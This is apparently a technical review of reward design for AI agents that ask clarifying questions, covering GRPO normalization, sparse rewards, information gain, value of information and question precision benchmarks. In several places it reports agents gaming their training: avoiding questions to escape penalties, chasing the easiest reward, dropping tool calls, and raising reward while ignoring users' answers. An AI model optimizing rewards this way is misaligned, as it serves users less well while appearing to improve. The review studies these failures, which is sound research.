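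This is the work of one independent researcher, and an agent could collect the extra reward by staying somewhere predictable. Wang's program also pooled the individual steps of all runs before normalizing, which allows much larger advantages than comparing whole sessions does. Still, a penalty for questions can cause trouble in the same way. If four runs fail after 0, 0, 3 and 3 questions and the penalty applies to failures, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The agent then learns not to ask questions on the tasks it can't yet do. A success-gated score avoids this because every failed run gets zero.

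Chang and colleagues found evidence that the size of a penalty still matters overall. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with ordinary GRPO and penalized text written after the model first reached its answer. The smaller of two penalties improved accuracy by 4.0% more and reduced length by 4.4% less than the larger one. This fits the derivation, since many of their groups probably contained both right and wrong answers. The size of the penalty should matter less as these mixed groups become rare, so a value that a developer tunes early in training may have quite a different effect near the end.

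### Changing the normalization

Bay and Yearick describe two well-known variants of GRPO as different treatments of the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") doesn't divide by it. DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. GDPO, a third variant from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, at the chip company NVIDIA, normalizes each kind of reward separately before adding them up. For the four successful bookings, they work out as follows:

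| Method | Advantages of the 3- and 5-question runs, charge of 0.05 | Charge of 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.05 and −0.05 | +0.001 and −0.001 |
| DAPO, filtering on success | group discarded | group discarded |
| GDPO, with the charge as a weight | +0.05 and −0.05, before a final rescaling | +0.001 and −0.001, before a final rescaling |

Dr. GRPO is the simplest way to make the size of the question penalty matter again, because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. But when Liu and colleagues dropped that division while training a small model to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting, the model didn't reliably learn the format. It learned correct calls as well as it did under GDPO.

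DAPO's effect depends on what its filter checks. If it checks the total reward, a group of successes with different numbers of questions passes, and the size of the penalty still cancels out. Chang and colleagues filter on correctness, which removes such groups. The penalty then acts only in groups that mix successes and failures, where its size matters. However, this filter discards every group whose runs differ only in wasted questions, and for a strong agent those are most of the groups.

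GDPO keeps these groups. The success reward contributes nothing because it is the same for every run, while the question counts contribute +1 or −1, scaled down by the developer's weight. The program then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of tasks. The weight still limits the effect of the question counts as long as other tasks in the batch have failures, but if every run in the batch succeeded, the rescaling would cancel the weight again. Liu and colleagues also found that a model often pursues whichever reward is easiest, even when its weight is low, and asking fewer questions is easy. They recommend giving the easier reward only when the harder one passes a threshold, so a run would earn credit for asking fewer questions only if it succeeded.

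In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied tool calls and kept GRPO but changed the reward and the group. In 221 runs of two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on research tasks, 68.0% of the calls could have been removed without losing evidence for the answer. The share of runs with at least one removable call was similar for the smaller model (85.7%) and the larger (80.2%). Ye and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the cause lies in how developers train such models, though they didn't test that by changing the training.

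Their reward multiplies success by an efficiency factor, which compares the number of tool calls with a reference number fixed for each task before training. Unlike a group average, this reference doesn't shrink as the agent's runs get shorter. They also add one successful run from the training data to every group. If all the agent's own runs stop calling tools and fail, the added run raises the group's average reward, so the agent's runs get negative advantages. At the largest model size, the agent trained with a conventional efficiency reward drifted toward making no calls partway through training, while the agent trained with their method did not. A penalty on questions carries the same risk, because an agent can avoid it entirely by asking none.

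### When an agent never learns to ask

The most direct test of sparse reward uses a simulated household robot. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ask-to-Act, a task in which a user asks for something like "the cup" in a home with several cups. The robot has to find the candidates, ask yes/no questions about appearance, location or size, and put the right object in the right place. At each step, a small vision-language model with 0.5 billion parameters either chooses one of 116 ready-made skills, such as picking up a bowl, or writes a question.

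At every step, the full reward adds up five terms:

reward = 10 × success + 2.5 × subgoal + useful question − 0.05 × question over budget − 0.01

The first term rewards finishing the task, and the second rewards intermediate steps such as picking up the right cup. The third gives 1/K for each useful question, up to a total of 1, where K is the smallest number of questions that could settle the task. The fourth penalizes each question beyond a budget, normally K, and the last penalizes every step. To decide which questions were useful, Ramrakhya and colleagues gave another language model the complete state of the simulated home and the identity of the target, and had it list every good sequence of questions in advance.

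They then trained the same model with simpler rewards and tested it in homes it hadn't seen, and also on new kinds of ambiguity that needed more questions:

| Training or method | Success, unseen scenes | Success, unseen tasks | Questions asked ÷ questions needed, unseen scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success reward only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Subgoal reward | 34.9% | 16.5% | 3.8 |
| All five terms | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 |
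| All five terms, but unable to ask | 33.7% | 22.4% | 0.0 |
| Random choice of object, perfect movement | 37.3% | 23.7% | none |

The 0.0% success rate doesn't isolate the agent's ability to ask questions, because the agent hadn't learned to do the chores either. Picking an object at random succeeds 37.3% of the time if the robot can carry it to the right place. The agent had to get a long series of steps right by chance before it earned any reward.

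The subgoal agent had learned to move objects, and it asked nearly four times as many questions as necessary, yet it did no better than a random guess. It had learned to ask questions, but not which ones to ask or how to use the answers. Rewarding useful questions raised success by 55 percentage points and reduced the number of questions.

Ramrakhya and colleagues didn't use group-relative training or normalize advantages, and their success-only agent had no successes that could earn equal rewards. Their experiment is therefore evidence about sparse rewards, but not about whether a success-only reward leaves an agent that already succeeds wasteful. The experiment also started from a very small model. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given a few examples and a complete written description of the home, succeeded 96.2% of the time without any training on the task. A model that starts out knowing how to ask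 will sometimes succeed, and a success-only reward can reinforce those successes.

The agent with all five terms still asked 2.6 times as many questions as it needed. Each extra question lowered the reward by only 0.05, while success earned 10, so the penalty was weak. Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained agents with budgets of K, K+1, K+2 and K+4 questions. Agents with larger budgets succeeded more often and asked more questions per task, so some of the questions beyond the minimum evidently helped.

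### Improving without using the answers

An agent can also earn more reward during training while its questions get no better. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, found this in tasks where an agent questions someone before giving a final answer, and the reward depends only on that answer. In one task, the agent questions a simulated patient, then picks an answer to a medical question. During training, the reward rose, but new information per question stayed flat or fell.

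To see whether the agent was using the patient's replies, they replaced every reply with "Unknown" and measured the drop in score:

| Agent | Score with real replies | Score with "Unknown" | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

The trained agent did better with no information from the patient than the untrained agent did with all of the patient's information. It had mostly learned to guess better from the opening description, and it had also become more likely to stick to its first judgment. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the paper's main results list a score of only 50.50 for ordinary training of the same model on this task.

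Their explanation is that asking questions and using the answers depend on each other. If the agent asks an excellent question but ignores the reply, its final answer is the same as after a useless question. The reward is therefore also the same, and training does not favour the excellent question. An agent that asks useless questions, in turn, gets no informative replies to practise on. Zou and colleagues tested the first half of this explanation by keeping the questions fixed and having hand-written rules or a stronger model interpret the replies. Good questions then correlated much more strongly with reward.

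They also prove a limit on how fast the agent can escape. Let I be the information its questions obtain, as measured by an ideal reasoner, and let C be the progress it makes from the replies. For an agent that is poor at both, one small training step of size η changes them by at most about

gain in I ≤ η × α × C

gain in C ≤ η × (β₁ × I + β₂ × C)

where α, β₁ and β₂ are constants. If C is close to zero, the reward can hardly improve the questions at all. The result assumes, among other things, that the agent starts out poor at both, so it doesn't show that a capable model would get stuck. Zou and colleagues ran their main experiments on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters from 2024. They saw the same problem under GRPO, so running each task several times didn't remove it.

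The proposed remedy, AReW, leaves the reward unchanged and adjusts the advantages within each run. It slightly raises the advantages of questions that drew new information and lowers those of questions that didn't by the same total, and it does the same for the agent's belief updates. On the medical task, adjusting only the questions' advantages raised the score from 50.50 to 57.25, and adjusting both raised it to 61.25. Across tasks and models, AReW beat ordinary training in 27 of 28 comparisons.

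Some of that gain may not come from the labels. When Zou and colleagues flipped half the labels at random, which destroys their information, the score on one preference task was still 30.3, compared with 18.3 for ordinary training and 80.3 with correct labels. Flipping 20% gave a better score than flipping 10%, so the results vary a lot from run to run. Correct labels probably do help, since 80.3 is far above 30.3, but smaller gains are less reliable.

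### Rewarding the questions and leaving out success

*Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (Ghoroghchian, Scoccola et al., 2026) compares a success-only reward with one that depends only on the questions asked. Its benchmark, AmbiTab, contains vague database requests, each with a list of its ambiguities. "List the top earners", for example, leaves open how many people to list and what counts as earnings. One model asks the questions, and a separate model writes the database query.

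The question-F1 reward combines question precision p and question recall r within one session:

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

Here, p is the share of questions that settled at least one new ambiguity, and r is the share of ambiguities that the agent settled. An agent that asks nothing useful scores 0. If the request has no ambiguities, the agent scores 1 for asking nothing and 0 for asking anything.

In the flight example, session A settles three facts with three questions, so its F1 is 1. Session B takes five questions to settle the same facts, so its precision is 0.6, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.75. Session C gets zero, even when its guess is right. The reward separates A from B without a penalty that needs tuning. Under GRPO, a group of A and B sessions still gets advantages of +1 and −1, because the normalization scales up this difference too.

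Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained the asking model in groups of 16 runs and tested it on six datasets, always with the same query-writing model. The averages were:

| Training of the asking model | Task success | Question precision | Question recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.4% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| Success-only reward, rule-based simulated user, 16 updates | 51.7% | 29.2% | 70.7% |
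| Success-only reward, language model as user, 40 updates | 51.9% | 29.2% | 70.9% |
| Question-F1, rule-based simulated user, 40 updates | 54.6% | 31.8% | 77.4% |

The agents trained with a reward that ignored success succeeded most often. This is probably because a correct query also depends on the model that writes it, so a success-only reward often penalizes good questions for that model's mistakes. The success-only agents' precision barely changed, as one would expect if wasted questions don't affect their reward.

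The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, though. One success-only agent had less than half as many updates as the question-F1 agent, and the other trained with a different simulated user. Ghoroghchian and colleagues also trained each agent only once, and they don't claim that the results show which reward is better in general.

Question-F1 also improved recall more than precision. After training, more than two thirds of the agent's questions still settled nothing new. Rewording the prompt improved precision far more. The trained agents all used a prompt that tells the model to keep lists of ambiguous and resolved terms. With a simpler version of this checklist, the untrained model's precision was 57.4% instead of 28.7%, while recall and success stayed within a percentage point. A developer whose agent asks too many questions should probably try rewording the prompt before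 changing the reward.

A separate run used a sparse reward, given only for success, on a dataset with very difficult queries. Few groups contained both a success and a failure. In the other groups the rewards were all the same, so the program discarded them, which left the agent little to learn from. Recall fell from 66.8% to 59.4% over 40 updates, and the run later crashed for reasons the researchers don't identify.

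### Turn limits and discounting

Training can favour short conversations even when every success earns the same reward. Most setups limit the number of turns, so an agent that wastes too many fails. Many reinforcement learning programs also discount later rewards, multiplying each reward by a number slightly below 1 for every step of delay. With a discount of 0.99, a success worth 10 now is worth 9.9 if it comes one step later.

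A turn limit affects only the sessions that reach it, and session B ends well short of τ-bench's limit. AmbiTab's limit is much tighter, at two questions more than the number of ambiguities, but the success-only agents still had a precision of 29.2%. If a request has one ambiguity, an agent can ask all three questions, resolve the ambiguity with one of them, and lose no reward.

Discounting is a better reply because it does break ties. If session A succeeds two steps sooner than session B, A's reward is about 2% higher. But GRPO usually gives the whole run one undiscounted reward. If a developer adds a discount of 0.99 per question, the four successful bookings get rewards of 0.970, 0.970, 0.951 and 0.951, which again produce advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The discount therefore acts as a penalty on questions and has the same problem of scale.

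Ask-to-Act already had a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 0.01 per step, even in the success-only version. Neither could help an agent that never succeeded, because pressure to finish sooner doesn't produce a success to reward. They also didn't stop the best agent from asking 2.6 times as many questions as necessary, even with an additional penalty for exceeding the question budget. Stronger time pressure might have shortened its conversations, but a discount applies equally to a repeated question, a question that identifies the right cup and a walk across the room.

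## Deciding which questions are uninformative

To reward good questions or penalize bad ones, developers must first be able to tell them apart. AmbiTab's lists of ambiguities make this easy. Without such a list, a developer has to work out what the agent already knew, what it could have found by itself, and what it would have done with the answer.

### Four ways to waste a question

An agent that is changing the flight booking could waste a question in any of these ways:

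| Question | Why the user shouldn't have to answer it |
| --- | --- |
| "Which date would you like?" | The user has already given the date. |
| "Do you want a nonstop flight?" | The user's saved profile says to book only nonstop flights, and the agent can open it. |
| "Which fare code does the new ticket need?" | Airline staff know this, but passengers don't. |
| "Would you like a window or an aisle seat?" | The airline assigns seats at check-in, so the agent can't use the answer. |

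Repeated questions are the easiest to detect because the earlier answer is in the transcript, but asking again is reasonable if the first answer was garbled or the user has since contradicted it.

To detect the second kind, a developer has to know what the agent could have looked up. In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) designed 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone so that every detail missing from a request is either in a log given to the agent or known only to the user. The log contains 3,051 past events in the life of one invented user. If the user asks to book their usual restaurant for tomorrow, the agent should look up the restaurant in the log and ask for the time and party size, which the log doesn't contain.

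Records can be misleading, though. In ten of the tasks, the user's recent choices differ from an older habit, for instance when someone switches from window to aisle seats. Agents made worse choices for the user on these tasks than on the benchmark as a whole. Ning and colleagues expect the agent to notice the trend without asking, which seems strict when a booking is hard to undo.

Questions like the one about seats are the hardest to detect automatically, because a developer has to predict what the agent would do after each possible answer.

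### Why the reply shouldn't decide

Scoring a question by the reply it got can mislead. Suppose an agent with eight flights to choose from starts by asking, "Do you want the evening nonstop on the 9th?" One time in eight, the user says yes, and the agent has found the flight with a single question. Scored by that reply, the question looks far better than asking for the date, which always leaves four flights. The other seven times, the user says no, and the question rules out only one flight. An agent that names flights one at a time needs 4.4 questions on average, while session A always needs three.

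The opposite mistake is to mark down a question because the reply confirmed what the agent expected. If the agent is 90% sure which flight the user wants and asks to confirm, nine replies in ten change nothing. The tenth prevents a wrong booking, and the agent can't know in advance which reply it will get.

Scores based on replies can still be right on average, because good and bad luck cancel out over many sessions, but they are unreliable for any single question. In *FDE-Bench*, a benchmark of 49 business projects with unstated requirements, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by hiding the simulated customer's replies from the language models that judge the agent's questions. The judges are given each requirement and the questions. The drawback is that a question gets full credit even if the customer never gave the fact or the agent ignored it. *When Search Agents Should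 Ask* (2026), which introduces the *DiscoBench* benchmark for search agents, reports how often the agent asked the right question and, separately, how often it asked the right question and then made progress.

### Information gain

Information gain is the fall in uncertainty about what the user wants that an answer brings, measured in bits. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

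where p is the probability of each possibility and the sum runs over all of them. For eight equally likely flights, H is 3 bits, which is the number of yes/no answers needed to single one out by halving the list each time.

The information gain of a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it, weighting each possible answer by its probability:

gain = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

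Asking for the date splits the eight flights 4/4. Either answer reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2, so the gain is 1 bit. Asking about the evening nonstop on the 9th splits them 7/1. Seven flights remain (2.81 bits) with probability 7/8, and one remains (0 bits) with probability 1/8. The average remaining uncertainty is 2.46 bits, so the gain is 0.54 bits. Session A's three questions gain 1 bit each, while the two repeated questions in session B gain nothing.

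This calculation uses only what the agent knew when it asked, so luck doesn't affect it. It also gives zero to the fare code question, because the agent should expect "I don't know" whichever flight the user wants. However, it gives a full bit to the seat question if the user is equally likely to prefer either seat, because the answer reveals something the user wants, even though the agent can do nothing with it.

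Developers can also train agents on this quantity. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), for example, uses it to score the questions that tool-calling agents ask.

### Value of information

The value of information is the expected improvement in the agent's final decision from hearing an answer before deciding. The agent first works out how much it can expect to earn by acting now:

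V(now) = the highest value, over all actions, of Σ p × (reward for that action)

Here p is the probability of each thing the user might want. The agent then does the same for each possible answer:

value of information = Σ P(answer) × V(after that answer) − V(now)

If the result is greater than the cost of bothering the user, the agent should ask.

Suppose two flights remain, and the agent thinks the user wants the first with probability 90% and the second with probability 10%. The right booking earns 1. The value of asking which one depends on how bad a wrong booking is:

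| | A wrong booking earns 0 | A wrong booking earns −5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Book the likelier flight now | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Ask, then book | 1 | 1 |
| Value of information | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Information gain | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |

If asking the user a question carries a penalty of 0.2, the agent should ask only when a mistake would be serious. Information gain is the same whether a mistake would be serious or minor, because it depends only on the probabilities.

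The repeated question, the fare code question and the seat question all have zero value of information. The nonstop question counts as uninformative only if the calculation includes opening the profile as something the agent can do now. Otherwise the answer seems valuable, because the agent appears to have no other way of getting it.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and points out that the value of a question should depend on when the agent asks it. For example, asking for the date is worth nothing once the agent has bought a ticket that can't be changed.

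Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, prove the well-known result that an answer can't lower the expected reward, before subtracting any penalty for asking, because the agent can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The proof assumes that the agent updates its probabilities correctly and has the same actions available afterwards. They also show that information gain is the special case of value of information where the reward is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the truth. An agent that maximizes information gain therefore acts as if its job were to know what the user wants, whether or not that helps with the task.

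Value of information also has a weakness if the agent looks only one question ahead. In the eight-flight example, suppose the right booking scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. A question that splits the flights 4/4 raises the agent's chance of booking the right one from 1/8 to 1/4. A question that splits them 7/1 also raises it to 1/4, because the agent is certain one time in eight and otherwise picks among seven. Both questions are worth 0.125, although the first leaves the agent much better placed for the next question.

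The same agent may also stop too early. If each question carries a penalty of 0.2, the agent won't ask the first one in session A, because it raises the expected reward by only 0.125. The agent guesses instead and earns 0.125 on average. But the second and third questions would raise the expected reward by 0.25 and 0.5, so asking all three would earn 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Planning several questions ahead would solve this, but the number of possible conversations grows quickly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues look one step ahead and list this as a limitation.

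### Asking only when the benefit exceeds the cost

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an agent that follows this rule without any training. At each turn, a language model gives a probability to every candidate for what the user wants and proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. For each candidate, the model predicts how the user would reply. Weighting those predictions by the candidates' probabilities gives the chance of each answer. The program then adds each possible answer to the conversation as if the user had given it, and the model estimates the probabilities again. The agent asks the best question if its value exceeds the cost, and acts if none does. The cost is a fixed amount per question, which the researchers chose. (In other designs, a language model judges how much of the user's attention a question takes.)

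They tested this with GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks:

- guessing one of 100 animals, where a correct guess earns 1;
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, where a correct diagnosis earns 10;
- choosing one of three flights for a user whose five earlier choices the agent can see;
- buying a product online after the researchers removed details from the request.

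The other methods were to ask nothing, to ask a fixed number of questions, to let the model decide when it had asked enough, and to ask until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. Dong and colleagues combined the animal and disease tasks into one score, in which ten animal games count alongside one diagnosis. With Gemini, the results were:

| Cost per question | Best other method | Its score | Value of information |
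| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | Confidence of 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Confidence of 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Confidence of 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

This comparison favors the other methods, because Dong and colleagues tried many settings of them and kept the best one for each cost. A developer would have to repeat that search whenever the task or the cost changed. The value-of-information agent needed no tuning, so matching the best setting is a good result, and the agent beat that setting at the three lower costs.

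The last row is more worrying. An agent that asks only when the answer is worth more than the penalty for asking should on average do at least as well as one that never asks. A score below zero suggests the agent overestimated the value of its questions, though chance may have played a part.

With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, a fixed method that asked up to 20 questions scored 14.40, slightly more than the 14.14 for value of information. The fixed method asked 20 questions per animal and 10 per diagnosis, while value of information asked about 12 and 8. When the penalty is this small, there is little to gain from choosing questions carefully. At a penalty of 0.05, value of information led by 9.07 to 8.30, but its questions per animal fell only from 11.8 to 11.5. With Gemini, they fell from 8.5 to 4.2.

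On the flight task with GPT-4.1, the agent scored 0.35 and asked 1.5 questions on average, while the best other method scored 0.32. On the shopping task, it tied with the best other method at the lower penalty per question. At the higher penalty it scored 0.52, against 0.54 for asking nothing. Dong and colleagues say their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but in their tables it did worse in five, three of them by small margins.

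The method depends on the model's probabilities, which were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. Even small errors can change whether the agent asks. In the example with two flights and a penalty of 5, if the agent is 99% sure of a flight that is right only 90% of the time, it values asking at 0.06 instead of 0.6 and books without checking.

A worse failure occurs when the agent overlooks a choice entirely. Ning and colleagues describe an agent that had to book a round trip without being told the dates. It accepted the dates the app had already filled in and never treated them as the user's choice. Neither formula can help here, because the agent would calculate both over a list of possibilities that all have the same dates.

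Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared value of information directly with information gain, using the same model and the same way of estimating probabilities. In one of their tasks, a simulated user asks an ambiguous factual question with one meaning in mind, and another model scores the agent's answer from 0 to 1. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B and the most generous limits on message length, the results were:

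| Agent | Questions | Answer score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers immediately | 0 | 0.495 |
| Maximizes information gain | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Maximizes value of information | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Sees the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

The agent's answers were only slightly better, but it needed far fewer questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, the scores were also close, and the information-gain agent again asked more questions. In another version, the user could correct a wrong answer and let the agent try again. The value-of-information agent then asked fewer questions because mistakes did less harm. The same would apply to booking a flight that the user can change for free.

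### Which missing facts matter in software tasks

Calculating the value of every question takes many calls to a model. It takes fewer to find out once which kinds of facts usually matter in a field, and then favour questions about those. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, did this for agents that fix software. They used 500 real bug reports that come with tests for checking a fix. GPT-5 labelled six kinds of information in the reports, such as error messages and version numbers, and rewrote each report with some kinds left out. On a sample of 700 rewritten reports, the agent's success rate was 23.7%, compared with 43.8% with the full text.

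They then trained simple statistical models to predict success from which kinds of information were present, and used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit among them. The method measures how much the prediction changes when one kind of information is added, averaged over combinations of the other kinds. Error information had the largest average effect (0.183), followed by details of how to implement the fix (0.098), expected behaviour (0.057) and external references (0.036).

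This ranking is weak evidence because the confidence intervals overlap, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues call the order a trend rather than a significant result. They report that the statistical models predicted success with over 80% accuracy, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common outcome. But if the agent succeeded on only 23.7% of the reports, always guessing failure would be right 76% of the time, so the models may have learned much less than that comparison implies.

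They also argue that the facts people most often leave out are not the ones that matter most. They write that 65% of unclear reports lack the expected behaviour and 33% lack error information, but their table has the two figures reversed. If the table is right, error information is both the most often missing and the most important, and much of their argument no longer holds.

A good question must also be one the user can answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues treated a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or copy, such as a stack trace (the program's record of where it crashed) or the Python version. Unanswerable ones asked about the program's internal workings, such as the order in which its components run. The full report is an imperfect guide to what the user knows,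 because its writer could probably answer some questions it doesn't cover.

They used both findings to train Clariti, a model with 8 billion parameters that writes a set of questions before a separate agent starts work. The score for a set of questions is the average of four parts, each between 0 and 1:

score = ¼ × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the shortened report doesn't already answer. Diversity is the share that don't resemble one another or the model's questions about other reports. Answerability is the share that the user can answer, and relevance is the average importance of the facts requested, with weights from the Shapley analysis. If either of the first two parts falls below one half, the set earns nothing for the parts that follow. Without this order, a question that the report already answers would score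 full marks for answerability.

The score covers three of the four kinds of waste, though it measures relevance only by broad category. It doesn't penalize questions the agent could answer by reading the code.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't use task success as the reward because it would be too expensive. Every set of questions would need a complete attempt at the repair, with up to 30 steps, and the result wouldn't show why the questions had helped or failed. They measured success only afterwards, on 250 reports:

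| Source of the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Answerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | none |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| Clariti | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| Clariti before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38.2% |
| Clariti trained without answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
| Clariti trained without relevance | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39.0% |
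| No questions, full report | 41.6% | 0 | none |

Clariti solved only three more tasks than GPT-5 but asked 41% fewer questions. It devoted 26.4% of its questions to error information, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5, which fits the aim of the relevance score.

The table doesn't support all of the reasoning behind the score, though. Training without the answerability part lowered success by 12.4 percentage points, but the share of answerable questions fell by only 3.2 points. GPT-5 Nano had an even lower share but solved more tasks. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think unanswerable questions actively confuse the repair agent, but something else probably contributed to the drop. Removing the relevance part lowered success by 4.8 points, which could be due to chance with 250 tasks.

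### Question precision and recall

When someone has recorded which facts a task requires, a developer can score a whole session without estimating probabilities, using question precision (the share of questions that were needed) and question recall (the share of needed facts obtained by asking). Both measures are needed because an agent can get high precision by asking only one question that is clearly needed, and high recall by asking about everything.

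*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five missing facts. An agent that asks 50 questions and obtains four of the facts has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%. Its F1, which combines the two as the AmbiTab reward does, is only 14.5%.

Researchers use these names for different calculations, and the differences affect whether a repeated question counts as waste. Trinh and colleagues count every question that targets a missing fact as relevant, so a repeat doesn't lower precision (although they do penalize repeats in training). Ning and colleagues divide the number of different facts obtained by the number of requests, so it does. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) records only whether the agent asked anything in a session that called for it. *When and What to Ask* (2026) instead records whether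 the agent kept asking after it had everything it needed. For the two flight sessions, this gives:

| Measure | Session A | Session B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision, Trinh and colleagues | 1 | 1 |
| Precision, Ning and colleagues | 1 | 0.6 |
| Asked when it needed to, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* | Yes | Yes |
| Asked after it had everything, *When and What to Ask* | No | Yes |

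A developer who wants to discourage repetition should use the second or fourth measure.

Recent models differ widely on precision and recall, partly because of their instructions:

| Benchmark and model | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HiL-Bench, GPT-5.5 | 53% | 53% |
| iPrefBench, Claude Opus 5 | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| iPrefBench, Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| iPrefBench, Claude Sonnet 5 with a separate step for questions | 85.0% | 42.5% |
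| FDE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% | 36.5% |

In the fourth row, Ning and colleagues made the agent look for gaps and ask about them before it started work. Precision fell by 18 points, but the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. For an agent that asks too little, a fall in precision may be acceptable.

These measures depend on the accuracy of the judge that matches questions to facts. In a test against human labels, HiL-Bench's judge accepted 91% of the valid questions, so an agent that asked only valid questions could score a precision of about 91%. Ning and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people on 93.9% of precision judgments. Errors of this size don't matter when comparing 37% with 66%, but they could easily reverse the order of two agents whose scores are a few points apart.

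The larger difficulty is getting a reliable record of what the agent needed to ask. Trinh and colleagues removed facts from existing tasks and then ran two checks. Models that couldn't ask questions had to fail at least 95% of the time, which rules out facts that an agent could guess or look up. With all the facts restored, at least one model had to succeed close to 90% of the time, which confirms that the missing facts were the main obstacle.

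For *FDE-Bench*, Li and colleagues took the facts from real projects instead. The engineer who had done the original work went through the discussions with the customer and listed what had to be settled. A fact stayed on the list only if the agent couldn't get it from the request or the data and it could affect the solution or the customer's acceptance of it. The 49 projects, each of which had taken an engineer more than a month, yielded 266 facts.

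Most developers can't prepare a record like this for ordinary conversations, and even this one omits any sensible question that the engineer and the customer never discussed. GPT-6 Astra's precision score counts 63.5% of its questions as matching nothing on the list, but some of those may have been reasonable, and the score doesn't show how many.

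## Charging a fixed price for each question or turn

Developers can discourage unnecessary questions by subtracting a fixed amount from the agent's reward for each question or turn. They don't need a list of which questions are necessary. The idea is much older than language models, and an early version based the amounts on users' ratings.

### Prices fitted to users' ratings

In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues combined task success and the costs of a dialogue into one score for agents that talk with people by voice:

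performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures success, each c is a cost such as the number of utterances, and α and the w's are weights. N converts each quantity into standard deviations above or below its average, so that the weights are comparable. To get κ, the researchers take the share of facts that the agent and user conveyed correctly, P(A), and correct it for the share they would get right by chance, P(E):

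κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

To find the weights, they ask users to rate their satisfaction and run a linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict the ratings. They illustrate this with invented data for two train timetable agents. Agent A checks each fact with a separate question and needs 23 utterances to find an evening train from Turin to Milan. Agent B builds its guesses into its next question, lets the user correct them, and needs 10. Agent A has the higher average κ (0.83 against 0.66), but users give B the higher rating (3.5 against 2). The regression produces

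performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(utterances spent on repairing misunderstandings)

The total number of utterances dropped out of the fitted formula because it was closely correlated with repairs (0.91). The numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence about real users, but the example illustrates that a fitted formula may penalize one kind of message instead of all of them.

PARADISE requires a questionnaire and a known right answer for every session, which are hard to get outside a test. According to the 2021 review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, developers now use PARADISE much less, partly because recent chatbots are too complex for it.

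### Twenty points for success, minus one per turn

Researchers who trained spoken-dialogue agents by reinforcement learning often used a simpler reward:

R = 20 × success − T

where success is 1 or 0 and T is the number of turns. Cuayáhuitl, Ryu and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Dialogue Reward Prediction for Open-Ended Conversational Agents*, cite a restaurant agent trained this way. Every turn costs a twentieth of a success, whatever the agent uses it for.

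Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Domain-Independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, replaced success with an estimate of the user's satisfaction. Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, kept the reward and built a better estimator:

R = 5 × (iq − 1) − T

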